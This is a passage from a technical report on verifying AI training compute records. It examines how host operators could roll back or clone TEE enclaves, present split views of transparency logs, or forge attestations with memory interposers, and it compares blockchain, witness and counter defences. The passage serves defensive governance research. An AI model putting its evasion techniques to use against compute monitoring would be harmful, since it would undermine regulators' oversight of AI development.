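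N ≥ 2(c + f_live) + f_safe + 1

Here c is the number of ordinary crashes the group must survive. The group must give no wrong answers even if an attacker controls f_safe machines, and must keep running even if an attacker controls f_live machines. With u = c + f_live, this is ROTE's condition again, except that the counts now include every machine on a compromised platform. If the largest platform has three machines, the group needs at least four in total to stay correct when an attacker takes over that platform. To also keep running and survive one further crash, it needs twelve.

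For compute records, all the machines owned by the operator being checked should count as one platform. If the operator owns m machines in the group, the group needs at least m + 2u + 1 machines, so at least 2u + 1 must belong to someone else. If the operator owns every machine, the group size N equals m, and no group is large enough to meet the condition.

The operator's own machines do not reduce the number of outside machines the group needs. That number is three if one outside machine may be unreachable, and ROTE's formula gives four if one might also be dishonest. It would be simpler to leave the operator's machines out, since they could also stall the group by withholding replies.

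The messaging service Signal already spreads its key recovery system across three clouds and several kinds of TEE, according to Mishra and colleagues. But they also note that there are few cloud providers and TEE types, which limits how many separate platforms a group can have. Different owners may still use the same processors, and a flaw in one type of TEE can affect every machine that uses it. Whether two such owners count as independent depends partly on whether the attack requires physical access, since the operator under scrutiny would not normally be able to enter the other owner's building.

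## Recording enclave state on a blockchain

A public blockchain is run by computers, called nodes, that belong to many separate owners. The nodes collect new entries into blocks and agree on the order of the blocks. This makes a blockchain one kind of consensus layer, meaning a set of machines that agree on a single order of events. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so the blocks form a hash chain. An enclave can record the latest hash of its log on the blockchain, where the host operator can't reset it. Since the nodes are already running, a regulator wouldn't have to recruit owners to run them.

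Blockchain developers use enclaves to run programs that need private data or random numbers. An ordinary blockchain can't run such programs because its nodes check each result by repeating the computation, which requires public data and the same answer from every node. The blockchain's single order of events might in turn protect the enclave from rollback and cloning. To find out how much protection it gives, Wilde and colleagues examined 29 designs that combine TEEs with blockchains.

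### The 29 designs

The designs range from academic proposals to platforms in or close to public use. Wilde and colleagues sorted them by what the enclaves do.

| Role of the enclaves | Designs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running smart contracts, which are programs whose results the blockchain records | 6 | Ekiden, Phala, Secret Network |
| Helping nodes reach consensus | 5 | Proof of Luck, MobileCoin |
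| Running a layer-two system, which works outside a main blockchain and reports its results there | 13 | Ten, FastKitten, Private Chaincode |
| Supporting other applications that use a blockchain | 5 | Town Crier, LSKV |

Wilde and colleagues considered rollback and cloning separately for each design, along with how the defence affected functionality, robustness and speed. Earlier researchers had noted that an operator can't fork FastKitten by rollback, but Wilde's team found that an operator could fork it by cloning.

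The paper found no standard defence. The designs use four techniques: enclaves without stored state, short-lived identities, a fixed set of clients, and ordering state through the ledger. Ledger ordering comes in three forms, and more than half of the designs combine at least two techniques.

### Defences that don't rely on the ledger's order

A stateless enclave saves nothing between runs, and its output depends only on the current input. Rollback can't affect it because there is no earlier state to restore. A verifier still has to check that the enclave received the right input, since the operator supplies it. This technique suits a program that answers self-contained requests, but not one that has to keep a running total of operations.

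Short-lived identities are the one-time instance keys described earlier. Five of the 13 layer-two designs use them, and none of the smart-contract platforms do. Most of the 29 designs instead seal a long-lasting key to disk, which every clone on the machine can use. Short-lived keys can stop cloning if someone keeps a list of valid keys and the verifier checks each answer against it. They don't stop rollback, because an enclave with a new key can still load old state.

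Some layer-two designs accept requests only from a fixed set of trusted clients, which compare their own records with the enclave's, much as in Lightweight Collective Memory. The comparison can reveal a rollback if the verifier is one of the clients or trusts them. But Wilde and colleagues point out that it is difficult to handle clients that go offline or act maliciously, and to add or remove clients over time.

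### Three ways to order state through the ledger

In the first form, transaction replay, every input goes on the ledger before the enclave processes it. After a restart, the enclave rebuilds its state from the ledger instead of a sealed file, checking the blocks from the beginning and processing every transaction again in order. This prevents rollback if the enclave receives the whole history, and two clones that read the same blocks reach the same state. The verifier has to check that the enclave has caught up with a recent block, because a history that stops early produces a valid but outdated state.

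Replay can be hard in practice. In *SGXonerated*, a review of four TEE-based smart-contract platforms, Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues report that they could not bring a Secret Network node up to date by replaying the chain from its first block, even though archive nodes held most of the old blocks. For a compute record, replay would also require every meter reading to be on the ledger, or stored where the enclave could find it and check it against the ledger.

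Timestamping avoids the long replay. The enclave seals its state as usual but includes the hash and height (position in the chain) of the last block it processed. It includes both in each answer to a client, which compares them with the current chain. Suppose the chain has reached block 5,000 and the answer has a height of 4,200. If the chain adds a block every 12 seconds, the answer is 2 hours and 40 minutes out of date. The client should also check that the hash belongs to block 4,200 on the chain it recognises, in case the enclave has followed a different branch.

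A timestamp lets the client detect that an enclave has loaded old state, but doesn't prevent the enclave from loading it. The timestamp covers only inputs that arrive through the ledger. Meter readings come from the machine itself, so a recent block height would not show that a compute log contains all of them. The readings, or a hash of them, would also need to be on the ledger.

The remaining form stores the state, or a hash of it, on the ledger. The enclave submits the hashes of its state before and after an update, and the ledger can check that the update starts from the latest recorded state. For the hash-chained log described earlier, whose latest head is h₃, an update could work as follows:

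1. The enclave unseals its log and checks that its head matches h₃, the latest value on the ledger.
2. It adds the fourth entry, computes the new head h₄ and seals the longer log to disk.
3. It signs a message containing h₃ and h₄ and submits it to the ledger.
4. The ledger accepts the message only if h₃ is still the latest value, and then replaces it with h₄.
5. The enclave waits for proof that the ledger has accepted h₄ before it releases any result that depends on the new entry.

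A clone that also starts from h₃ may produce a different fourth entry, with the head h₄′. If it submits h₃ and h₄′ after the ledger has accepted h₄, the ledger rejects the update. The ledger also rejects updates from an enclave that the operator has rolled back to h₂. It therefore records only one continuation of the log.

The clone can still sign h₄′ and give it directly to someone who doesn't check the ledger, so the verifier has to get the latest head from the ledger and compare it with the log. A ledger that stores only the hash can't restore a lost log, whereas replay can rebuild one from its inputs.

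Jean-Louis and colleagues call the evidence in the last step a proof of publication. In Ekiden, one of the research designs among the 29, the client receives a transaction's output only if the consensus nodes have provided this proof. Oasis, one of the platforms they reviewed, processes a transaction before it is on the chain but withholds the key to the results until it is. Both approaches prevent the operator from obtaining results for transactions that the network never accepted.

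Wilde and colleagues found that smart-contract platforms mostly rely on replay and timestamps, while consensus protocols and layer-two systems more often store state on the ledger. No consensus protocol in the study uses replay, and no enclave in the applications group stores its state on the ledger.

### Reaching the current chain

An enclave has no network connection of its own, so the host operator relays every block to it. The enclave can check the signatures or other evidence that makes a block valid, but an old block doesn't show whether newer ones exist. The operator can therefore withhold the latest blocks and give the enclave a valid but outdated chain. Wilde and colleagues write that the enclave must either take part in consensus itself or connect to an honest node, and that neither is trivial.

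Submitting something new to the ledger helps an enclave detect an old copy of the chain, because the old copy can't contain the new entry. Narrator's one-time set-up depends on this. According to Jean-Louis and colleagues, the developers of Ten, a layer-two system then called Obscuro, planned something similar for restarts. The enclave that orders transactions would have to wait or register with the network again before resuming.

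The regulator can look up the latest head without the operator's help, even if the operator has isolated the enclave. Unlike the enclave, it has a clock and its own network connection, and it can run a node or query several independent ones.

Storing data on a shared ledger doesn't protect against rollback if the enclave reads the data from a single machine's copy. *Revisiting Rollbacks on Smart Contracts in TEE-protected Private Blockchains*, by Lew, Torres and colleagues, studies this problem in Private Chaincode, which runs enclaves on the business blockchain platform Hyperledger Fabric. Each participating machine, or peer, has a database of the latest values on the ledger. The enclave gets values from its local peer and can verify that they are authentic, but not that they are current.

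Lew and colleagues give the example of a vault that holds a secret and a list of authorised users. Someone removes a user from the list and then stores a new secret. A malicious peer could give the enclave the old list with the new secret, and the enclave would reveal the secret to the removed user, even though the ledger's own copy of the list remains correct. If the peer supplies only old values, the removed user learns nothing new, and any update based on those values fails when the network validates it.

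A counter inside the enclave fits Fabric poorly. Fabric runs a program before it orders the transaction, and the client may never submit the result, so the counter could advance without the ledger changing.

Lew and colleagues instead have the client collect signed Merkle roots of the database from several peers and send them to the enclave. The enclave selects a root that satisfies the application's approval rules, checks every value against it and stops if one doesn't match. This assumes that more than half of the peers are honest. Slow peers could still lead the enclave to accept an older root, which returns the whole database to an earlier version. Lew and colleagues consider this acceptable because they mainly want to keep data confidential. It would be more serious for a compute record, because the older version might leave out recent work.

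At peak load with two peers, the method kept nearly 95 percent of the original throughput, while an earlier method, in which a separate enclave follows the entire ledger, kept about 65 percent. The earlier method also added 6,862 lines of trusted code, compared with 534 for the newer one. The throughput figures come from a single laptop that simulated SGX and the network delays, so they are weak evidence of performance across several organisations.

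### Finality and speed

A chain can also split without any attack. On Bitcoin, two nodes sometimes add different blocks at about the same time. Other nodes follow one branch or the other until one grows longer, and the network then drops the shorter one. Wilde and colleagues warn that chains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum provide only eventual consistency, which can weaken an enclave's protection during a split.

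Suppose the ledger accepts h₄ in a block that the network later drops. The latest recorded value is then h₃ again, and the ledger could accept h₄′ instead. An enclave that had already acted on h₄ would have a history that no longer matched the ledger. To avoid this, the enclave and the verifier should wait for finality, the point after which the network will not normally reverse a block. Bitcoin users often wait for six blocks, or about an hour. Ethereum normally takes about 13 minutes to finalise a block.

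Some blockchains finalise each block before they add the next one. Secret Network and Oasis, for example, use Tendermint, a protocol that requires more than two-thirds of the voting power to approve each block. Such a chain doesn't split as long as less than a third of the voting power is dishonest. A consortium ledger such as CCF can also confirm entries quickly, but someone has to choose its members.

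If each update has to wait for the previous one to be recorded, an enclave can record at most one update per block, even without waiting for finality. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, which allows about 300 updates an hour. Bitcoin adds one every 10 minutes on average, which allows about six. Systems such as ROTE and Narrator confirm an update within milliseconds on a local network.

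A compute log could record one hash on the ledger for several entries. If it saved an entry every minute and used Bitcoin, each hash would cover about ten entries. The ledger would not protect those entries until it confirmed the hash. A regulator that reads the log days later could tolerate this delay, as long as the enclave tracks which entries the ledger has confirmed.

The number of machines is a separate problem. If the 12,500 virtual machines in a run on 100,000 chips each recorded their log head once a minute, they would add about 2,500 entries to every 12-second block. Combining the heads in a Merkle tree and recording only the root would be more practical. Each virtual machine could use a proof of 14 hashes to confirm that its head was included. But the ledger would no longer check each machine's previous head automatically, so the verifier would have to check that each machine's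 successive heads belong to one continuous log.

### Repeating a random choice

Ordering enclave state on a ledger doesn't prevent an operator from running a randomised computation several times and submitting the most favourable result. If the result depends on random numbers generated inside the enclave, each clone of the enclave may produce a different result. The ledger records only the submitted result and doesn't show that there were others.

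Wilde and colleagues therefore recommend separate protection against cloning for any enclave whose program is not deterministic. The recommendation covers all four techniques, except where short-lived identities already limit each machine to one valid instance. A program that only adds up meter readings makes no random choices, so rerunning it on the same readings gives the same total.

### The flaws in Secret Network, Phala and Ten

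Secret Network launched the first public platform for TEE-based smart contracts in 2020. Jean-Louis and colleagues found that it had no defence against rollback or transaction replay, even though it has its own consensus protocol and earlier researchers had suggested that such platforms would keep their enclaves' state consistent automatically. Anyone running an ordinary node could make its enclave process transactions that the chain hadn't accepted. The researchers used this weakness to learn private account balances and the amounts of individual transfers. They also confirmed it on the public test network, whose enclave software the developers had signed.

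The ledger remained correct. Any false balances existed only on the attacker's node, so nobody could spend them. But the privacy of the accounts depended on what an operator could learn from their own enclave, and the network's agreement on the official balances did not protect that privacy.

Secret Network responded with version 1.7 of its software, which checks inside the TEE that a transaction belongs to a block before processing it. Jean-Louis and colleagues considered the fix incomplete because the enclave still didn't check stored values against the latest block, so an operator could still roll them back. The developers said they were working on Merkle proofs for every value the enclave reads. They also told users to assume that historical balances and transfer amounts might have been exposed.

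The same review found that Secret Network's developers could, in principle, decrypt every transaction. The platform sealed its keys so that any enclave signed by the developers could open them, including one written to reveal the keys. Phala and Oasis instead required proof that a software update was on the chain before an enclave released its secrets. Secret Network later adopted a stricter sealing method that limits access to code the community has explicitly approved, according to the proposal for *Secret Network v 1.18*. A compute meter would need similar control over updates, or its developer could replace the program while keeping its keys.

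Wilde and colleagues later found cloning flaws in Secret Network, Phala and Ten, and reported them to the developers on July 10, 2024. On Secret Network, an operator could return incorrect data to a client querying a smart contract. The developers acknowledged the problem on April 28, 2025, and said they were working on a fix based on the researchers' recommendations.

SCRT Labs, the company that developed the network, has since announced that it would end its work on the chain on September 1, 2026, and release the source code, as the forum post *Signaling Proposal* explains. Community members scheduled an upgrade for August 18 so that the network could continue without the company, according to *Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade*. The community would now have to do any further security work.

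On Phala, a cloned enclave that no longer received new blocks could give clients outdated answers. Phala's *Clarification on Worker Node Cloning Attacks* (2025) rated the problem low severity and said it was limited to older applications called Phat Contracts. The company said its standard client software already checked whether an enclave was up to date, and that it would add a block height or timestamp to every answer.

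It also argued that a random nonce in each request prevented an operator from returning an outdated response. This is only partly right, because a clone with old state can still include the new nonce in its answer. The block height addresses this problem if the client compares it with the chain.

Wilde and colleagues considered two other countermeasures for Phala. First, enclaves could exchange regular messages, called heartbeats, over a separate network and treat missing messages as a sign of isolation, though this still requires contact with an honest node. Second, short-lived identities could limit each node to one active instance. This would also address repeated random choices, which heartbeats and block heights do not.

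The affected system no longer operates. Phala stopped using SGX in September 2025, after researchers showed that they could forge SGX attestations (Phala, 2025). In November, it closed its original blockchain and moved to Ethereum. Its newer cloud service doesn't use a blockchain to keep enclaves up to date, so the company says this attack doesn't apply. Programs on that service that need rollback protection still need a way to confirm that their state is current.

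Ten's enclaves draw random numbers to decide which node will publish the next batch of transactions on Ethereum. An operator could increase its chance of being selected by running clones. Ethereum would still record the batches in a single order, but the selection would be unfair. Ten acknowledged the flaw on July 30, 2024, and said it would take steps based on the researchers' advice.

### Comparing the enclave's answer with the ledger

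These flaws arose when an enclave accepted old data or an unpublished transaction, when a client accepted an answer without comparing it with the chain, or when an operator could choose among several valid results before submitting one. None of them required anyone to rewrite the blockchain. A ledger orders whatever people submit to it. It protects a reader only if that reader, or an enclave acting on the reader's behalf, checks the answer against the current ledger.

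Even a matching entry may be false. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system that records its predictions on a blockchain. The paper notes that the chain makes a prediction immutable but doesn't show that the server computed it honestly. It suggests recording a hash of the approved model and running the model in a TEE, which it says would close this gap "almost entirely". That is too optimistic if the operator can restart the TEE from old state and neither the enclave nor the reader checks that the state is current.

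*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a related limit for oracles, which bring outside information to a blockchain program. An oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. Similarly, a signature can show which meter produced a reading, but not whether the reading is accurate.

### Attestations of AI work on a ledger

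Companies already put some attestations for AI services on blockchains. Secret Network (2026) reported that its confidential virtual machines could post attestations to two outside chains, zkVerify and Automata. Phala planned to register GPU servers on a chain automatically, starting with Intel TDX machines that use Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. These entries can help a customer identify the hardware or software behind a service, but they don't record how much computing went into training a model.

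Proposals for compute governance make little use of ledgers. Petrie and Aarne would use a public blockchain to show how old training data is, but not to store the current state of a FLOP log. Ansari describes a developer using a TEE to prove to a regulator that a training run stayed below a compute threshold or didn't use a prohibited dataset. A ledger could let several regulators see the latest version of such a statement.

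Allen and colleagues outline how to combine a blockchain and a TEE for AI more generally. The blockchain stores commitments to the model and its inputs, which fix both without necessarily revealing them. A TEE runs the model and signs the result, and a smart contract checks the signature. The arrangement assumes that the hardware's operator can be trusted, which a regulator checking that operator can't assume.

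## Transparency logs and independent witnesses

A transparency log needs only one keeper, whereas a blockchain needs many machines to agree on every entry. The keeper can still cheat but will find it hard to hide this from people who check. This may be enough for compute records. Consensus settles the order of competing entries from several parties, but a compute log normally has a single enclave as its author. Outsiders mainly need to detect whether the host operator has forked the log or rolled it back to an older version.

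### Certificate Transparency, step by step

The best-developed transparency logs are those that record website certificates. A browser accepts a website's identity because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate for the site. If the authority makes a mistake or is hacked, it may sign a certificate for an impostor. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the site's real owner can find the false one. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the 2021 revision of the standard, that the logs do not prevent bad certificates but let the people affected detect them. They add that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

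It works as follows:

1. Someone submits a certificate. The log's keeper returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
2. The keeper adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and signs a new tree head, which contains the time, the number of entries and the root hash.
3. Anyone who has the certificate can ask for an inclusion proof, which shows that the tree contains it.
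4. Anyone who saved an earlier tree head can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the newer tree still contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order.

An inclusion proof is the Merkle proof described earlier, with at most one hash for each level of the tree. Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so a proof in a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If 12,500 virtual machines each added an entry every minute for a year, the log would have about 6.6 billion entries, and a proof would still need at most 33 hashes.

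For a consistency proof, take the four-entry log from earlier, in which a₁ to a₄ are the hashes of the entries and p = H(a₁, a₂). A verifier saved the root when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. Write s for the hash that covers entries five to seven. The keeper sends a₃, a₄, p and s, and the verifier computes both roots:

old root = H(p, a₃)

new root = H(H(p, H(a₃, a₄)), s)

If the first result matches the saved root and the second matches the newly signed root, the first three entries are the same in both trees. According to Laurie and colleagues, such a proof for n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

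A verifier who has saved a tree head can therefore detect a rollback past that point. If the keeper goes back to three entries and adds a different fourth, no valid proof connects the new tree to the saved four-entry root.

### One log, two histories

The keeper could present a split view, showing two verifiers logs that differ in their fourth entry, so that they save different tree heads. Each would receive valid signatures and proofs as long as the keeper never mixed up the two versions. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split view circumvents their checks, and write that readers therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Clients that share an enclave and communicate only through its host face the same limit.

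Readers can expose a split view by comparing tree heads without going through the keeper, a practice called gossip. An earlier draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard describes comparing roots and consistency proofs as an efficient way to detect split views. Two heads with the same number of entries but different roots are lasting evidence of a split view, because the keeper signed both.

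Someone still has to make the comparison. In November 2024, the developer Adit Sachde wrote that browsers do not check whether every signed timestamp they receive led to an entry in the log. Instead, they require timestamps from two logs, which helps only if the logs' keepers don't collude.

A witness does the comparison for everyone. It is an independent party that saves the latest tree head it has seen from each log and signs a new one only if the two are consistent. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the steps:

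1. The log's keeper sends the witness a new tree head, the size of the last one the witness signed, and a consistency proof between them.
2. The witness checks the keeper's signature and compares the old size with its own record.
3. It checks the proof. If the log has not grown, the root must be identical.
4. It saves the new head, and only then returns its own signature, called a cosignature, with the time.

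The witness has to save the head first because it needs fresh state too. According to the protocol, a witness that handles two requests at once could overwrite a newer head with an older one and sign both. Restoring its disk from an old backup would make it just as unreliable.

Running the witness in a TEE does not by itself solve this problem. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* describes a 2025 prototype on Google's cloud whose enclave keeps no state. Google's key service holds the signing key, a Google storage service holds the saved tree heads, and access rules let only the approved program use them. The freshness of those heads therefore depends on Google's storage and access controls. According to the post, misuse of a witness's key is also much harder to detect than misuse of a log's key, because witnesses keep no history of what they signed.

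A cosignature from a single witness means only that nobody has shown that witness a split view, not that none exists, as a participant explained in 2022 on the mailing list run by developers of the Sigsum transparency log. The *tlog cosignature* specification therefore lets readers require a quorum of cosignatures before they trust a proof.

The quorum arithmetic is the same as for groups of enclaves. If there are M witnesses and a reader requires t cosignatures, any two tree heads that pass share at least 2t − M witnesses. In a split view, each of these shared witnesses has signed two conflicting heads. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest or forgetful witness is enough for a split view. With a threshold of four, a split view requires three such witnesses, but the log stops if two witnesses are offline.

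### Conflicting histories without an attacker

Tree heads can also conflict by accident. *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer's 2025 slides, counts 23 failures since 2016, 16 of which ended the log. Four of the fatal failures were inconsistent tree heads. One came from using the same key for a test log, one from a botched database recovery, and two from a 2020 incident in which a log operator connected a test log to the production database. In six other cases, log operators never added certificates they had promised to add.

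Conflicting signatures do not show whether an operator attempted a rollback attack or botched a recovery from a backup. A regulator that treated every conflict in a compute log as cheating would sometimes punish a careless administrator, but if it accepted "we restored the wrong backup" as an excuse, the log would deter very little. The regulator would need to set a rule in advance, and could require operators to use software that makes such accidents less likely. Ayer recommends returning the signed timestamp only after the new tree head is signed and stored, and using software that detects reused keys. Ayer estimates that these and other changes to how logs store data would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

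The web can tolerate the loss of a log. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes a log that became unusable when a single bit flipped, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. Web users were not affected. A compute record that exists in only one log would have no backup, so there is good reason to send its tree heads to several places.

### How witnesses compare with consensus

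| | Log without witnesses | Log with a quorum of witnesses | Consensus layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting histories | Readers can detect them later by comparing tree heads | Readers reject a tree head that lacks enough cosignatures | Members accept only one history |
| Delay | Up to the period the keeper has set | Roughly 1 to 10 seconds | Milliseconds on a local network, up to about an hour on Bitcoin |
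| Work for each participant | One keeper runs the log | A witness stores one tree head per log and checks a short proof | Every member takes part in agreeing on each update |
| Who must be honest | The keeper, unless readers compare notes | Enough witnesses that two quorums share an honest one | Enough members to meet the protocol's limit |

The witness delay is an estimate that developers discussed on the Sigsum mailing list in February 2024. Either end of the range would be acceptable for a log that saves once a minute.

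With a quorum of witnesses, detection comes close to prevention, because a careful reader rejects a forked log before relying on it. A consensus layer differs mainly in what happens after a fork. Its members would settle on one history and carry on, whereas witnesses do not choose between histories. If the keeper has sent different tree heads to different witnesses, each head may get too few cosignatures, and the log may be unable to continue. That may be acceptable for a compute log, because the regulator wants to know about the conflict in any case. It would be a bigger problem for a system that has to keep issuing licences to working chips.

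Lower overhead also favours the simpler design. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) proposes a log of the licences under which AI companies use web content. It uses a Merkle tree with signed heads instead of a blockchain, and claims "the same verifiability without consensus overhead". But it also states that the company running the log remains a trusted party, so the verifiability is not really the same. The log would need witnesses, or readers who compare tree heads, to match a blockchain's verifiability.

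Governments may also have political preferences. According to a Digital Bazaar specification, blockchains tend to make some governments nervous because of the politics of the underlying cryptocurrency, while central witnesses concentrate power.

The two approaches can be combined by having a consensus group keep the log. According to IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), Microsoft built its Signing Transparency service on CCF, the ledger that replicates its entries across several TEEs. The group keeps the log running when one machine fails, and outside witnesses could still check the group.

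### What companies already log

An attested program may still have flaws or a backdoor, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out. Several companies therefore publish the hashes of their TEE software in a transparency log, so that outsiders can inspect what users' devices will trust. An article in ACM Queue argues that such logs deter misconduct because they leave permanent traces of it.

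Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, announced in 2024, that runs AI models for iPhones and other devices. Apple publishes the measurements of all the code on its servers in an append-only log. A device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log. Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related updates came out first.

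The log does not cover what the servers do with each request. Recording that is largely unnecessary because Apple designed the servers to keep no user data. Each server generates new disk encryption keys whenever it restarts, so it can't read anything it stored before the restart. The servers are therefore stateless, like some of the blockchain enclaves described earlier, whereas a compute meter has to keep state.

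In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's cloud, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel's TDX. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company maintains an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. This ledger is a little closer to what compute governance needs, because it lists machines as well as programs. However, it only lists approved equipment and does not track how much computing each machine has done.

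WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on users' messages, follows a similar pattern. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the user's device checks the server's measurements against a log kept by a third party. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* identifies the third party as Cloudflare and says the log covers programs, revocation lists and the identities of authorised host machines. The log also covers models and system prompts, but keeps these private.

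A log of releases is useful only if outsiders can match its entries to code they can read. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system and found, among other high-severity problems, that outsiders could not reproduce the virtual machine images and that nothing enforced the separation between different kinds of log entry.

These logs would not expose a rollback or a clone of a compute meter, because an enclave restarted from old state and a cloned enclave both still run an approved release on approved hardware. Regulators could use a release log to establish which version of the metering program counts as valid, but they would need a second log for the meter's own records.

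### A private log with public tree heads

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes a design that could serve as this second log. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF in August, and the design is meant for records such as software inventories and the actions of AI agents. The producer keeps all entries on its own premises and sends witnesses only small signed summaries. Each summary contains the log's current size and hash, the size and hash from the previous summary, and the time. The producer must also declare the longest interval it will leave between summaries, so a missing one is noticeable.

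A witness must check that the "previous" values in a new summary match the last summary it accepted. If they don't, it must refuse the new summary and treat the mismatch as evidence that someone has altered the log. The witness will therefore refuse the next summary from an enclave that restarted from older state and then diverged, or from a clone with a conflicting history.

Entries added since the last witnessed summary do not have this protection, and Mih prohibits producers from claiming that they do. Someone could also backdate an entry within this period, which lasts as long as the declared interval plus the witness's delay. A compute log should therefore send summaries to its witness often.

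Existing software should be able to handle this. *Certificate Transparency* reports that IPng tested one of its witnesses at 600 requests per second and with 50,000 logs. Both figures exceed what a run on 100,000 chips would need if each of its 12,500 virtual machines kept its own log and sent a summary every minute. IPng had not yet launched its production witness when it published these figures, so the test is evidence of capacity but not of reliable service.

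The log entries are far too large to share. Petrie and Aarne estimate that their most detailed log would produce a gigabyte per second on 100,000 chips. At that rate, a 90-day run would produce nearly 8 petabytes. A million chips would produce 10 gigabytes per second, which is more than a solid-state drive can write. By contrast, if each of the 12,500 virtual machines sent a 32-byte hash every minute, the total would be 576 megabytes per day. Sending a single root that covers all of them each minute would take 46 kilobytes per day.

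If the operator shares only these hashes, it still holds the only copy of the entries. Mih notes that a witness therefore cannot look up a particular record. If the operator loses the entries, the summaries will show how many there were but not what they contained. The regulator would have to require the operator to keep the entries, and decide what happens if it can't produce them.

### What a hash and its timing reveal

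A developer may worry that even the summaries will give away secrets. According to Mih, a summary reveals only the size of the log and how often the producer issues summaries. But if the enclave adds an entry to a compute log whenever it finishes a piece of work, the log's growth could show when a run started, roughly how large it was and when it stopped for repairs.

Mih suggests adding dummy entries to hide the true number but does not define a method. A simple option would be to add exactly one entry every minute, whether or not the chips are busy. Certificate Transparency similarly requires the log's keeper to sign the unchanged root again with a new time during quiet periods. WhatsApp's log of users' encryption keys also publishes on a regular schedule, every 30 seconds according to slides about its Cloudflare auditor. Cloudflare sees only hashes of the users' details.

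Hashes can leak information when the original data is easy to guess. An inclusion proof for the third entry contains a₄, the hash of the fourth. If the fourth entry is just a chip count, someone could hash every plausible count and find the one that matches. The enclave can prevent this by including a long random number in each entry and revealing that number only to the auditor who inspects the entry.

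### Witnesses for rival states

A single national regulator could be its own witness, without a wider network, by saving each tree head from a developer's log and demanding a consistency proof with the next one. Choosing a witness is harder when two states want to check each other. Petrie and Aarne write that for international agreements, there may be no entity that all parties would trust with detailed access to their AI programs. A witness sees only hashes, so the states would not have to give it that access, but they would still have to trust it not to sign two conflicting histories.

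Even if each state runs its own witnesses, a fork can go undetected if neither state relies on the other's. A participant on the Sigsum mailing list explains that if two readers trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, a log could show each set a completely different tree without anyone noticing. Each state would then have a full set of valid cosignatures for a different history.

They could avoid this by requiring cosignatures from both sides on every tree head. A split view would then require a state's own witness to sign both versions. But either state could halt the log by withholding its signature. Adding a neutral third witness and accepting any two of the three would remove this veto, but one dishonest witness could then make a split view possible. Alternatively, the states could exchange the tree heads they have received, perhaps once a day. Each head is only a few hundred bytes,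 and two conflicting signatures would be evidence that either state could show to others.

Gomes argues that AI governance will probably need a multilateral institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such an institution could run the neutral witness. Current witness networks are much less diverse. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world host 15 dedicated witness devices, but all of them depend on the reputation of Google's TrustFabric team. Rival governments would probably not count those devices as 15 independent witnesses.

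### Sites cut off from the network

A witness can't check a site it can't reach. Some AI data centres may have no outside connection for security reasons, and others will lose theirs from time to time. In Certificate Transparency, keepers are expected to keep their logs available partly because intermittent downtime can be used to mask split views, as Ryan Sleevi explained on the Certificate Transparency Policy mailing list in 2016.

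Baskaran and colleagues deal with a similar problem on phones. An offline phone stores its signed receipts and submits them later, and the timestamps reveal any unusually long delay. An AI data centre could do the same with its tree heads. Under Mih's rules, the site would have declared how often it would report, so a gap would be visible. But the gap would not show whether a cable broke or the operator unplugged it.

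When the site reconnects, it can prove that its log still contains everything up to the last tree head the witness signed. The period since then is harder to check, because the witness sees only the history the operator submits and has no record of any other versions that existed during the outage. The window for backdating entries also grows from minutes to the length of the outage.

For that period, the record depends on defences inside the site, such as a counter in secure memory. Gomes proposes inspections of such sites, and an inspector could also act as a witness by bringing the last signed tree head, checking the consistency proof on site and signing the new head. With monthly visits, up to a month of records would depend on the site's own hardware at any time.

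## Forged attestations and physical access by the operator

Counters, quorums, blockchains and witnesses can help show that a compute record is current and that no other version exists. But they all accept a record because a genuine enclave appears to have signed it. An operator who has the hardware's signing key, or who can make a different program pass as the approved one, doesn't need to restore old state, because a new record with false contents would pass the same checks.

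Many developers who build on TEEs have argued that physical attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment that can observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They built theirs for less than $1,000 with parts from second-hand marketplaces.

### Four physical attacks

Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, academic researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module. All four assume that the attacker also controls the server's software, as a host operator does. The equipment costs in the table come from The Hacker News (2025), Chuang and colleagues, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). DDR5 is the memory type in current servers, and DDR4 is the previous generation.

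| Attack | Published | Memory | Equipment | Protection defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

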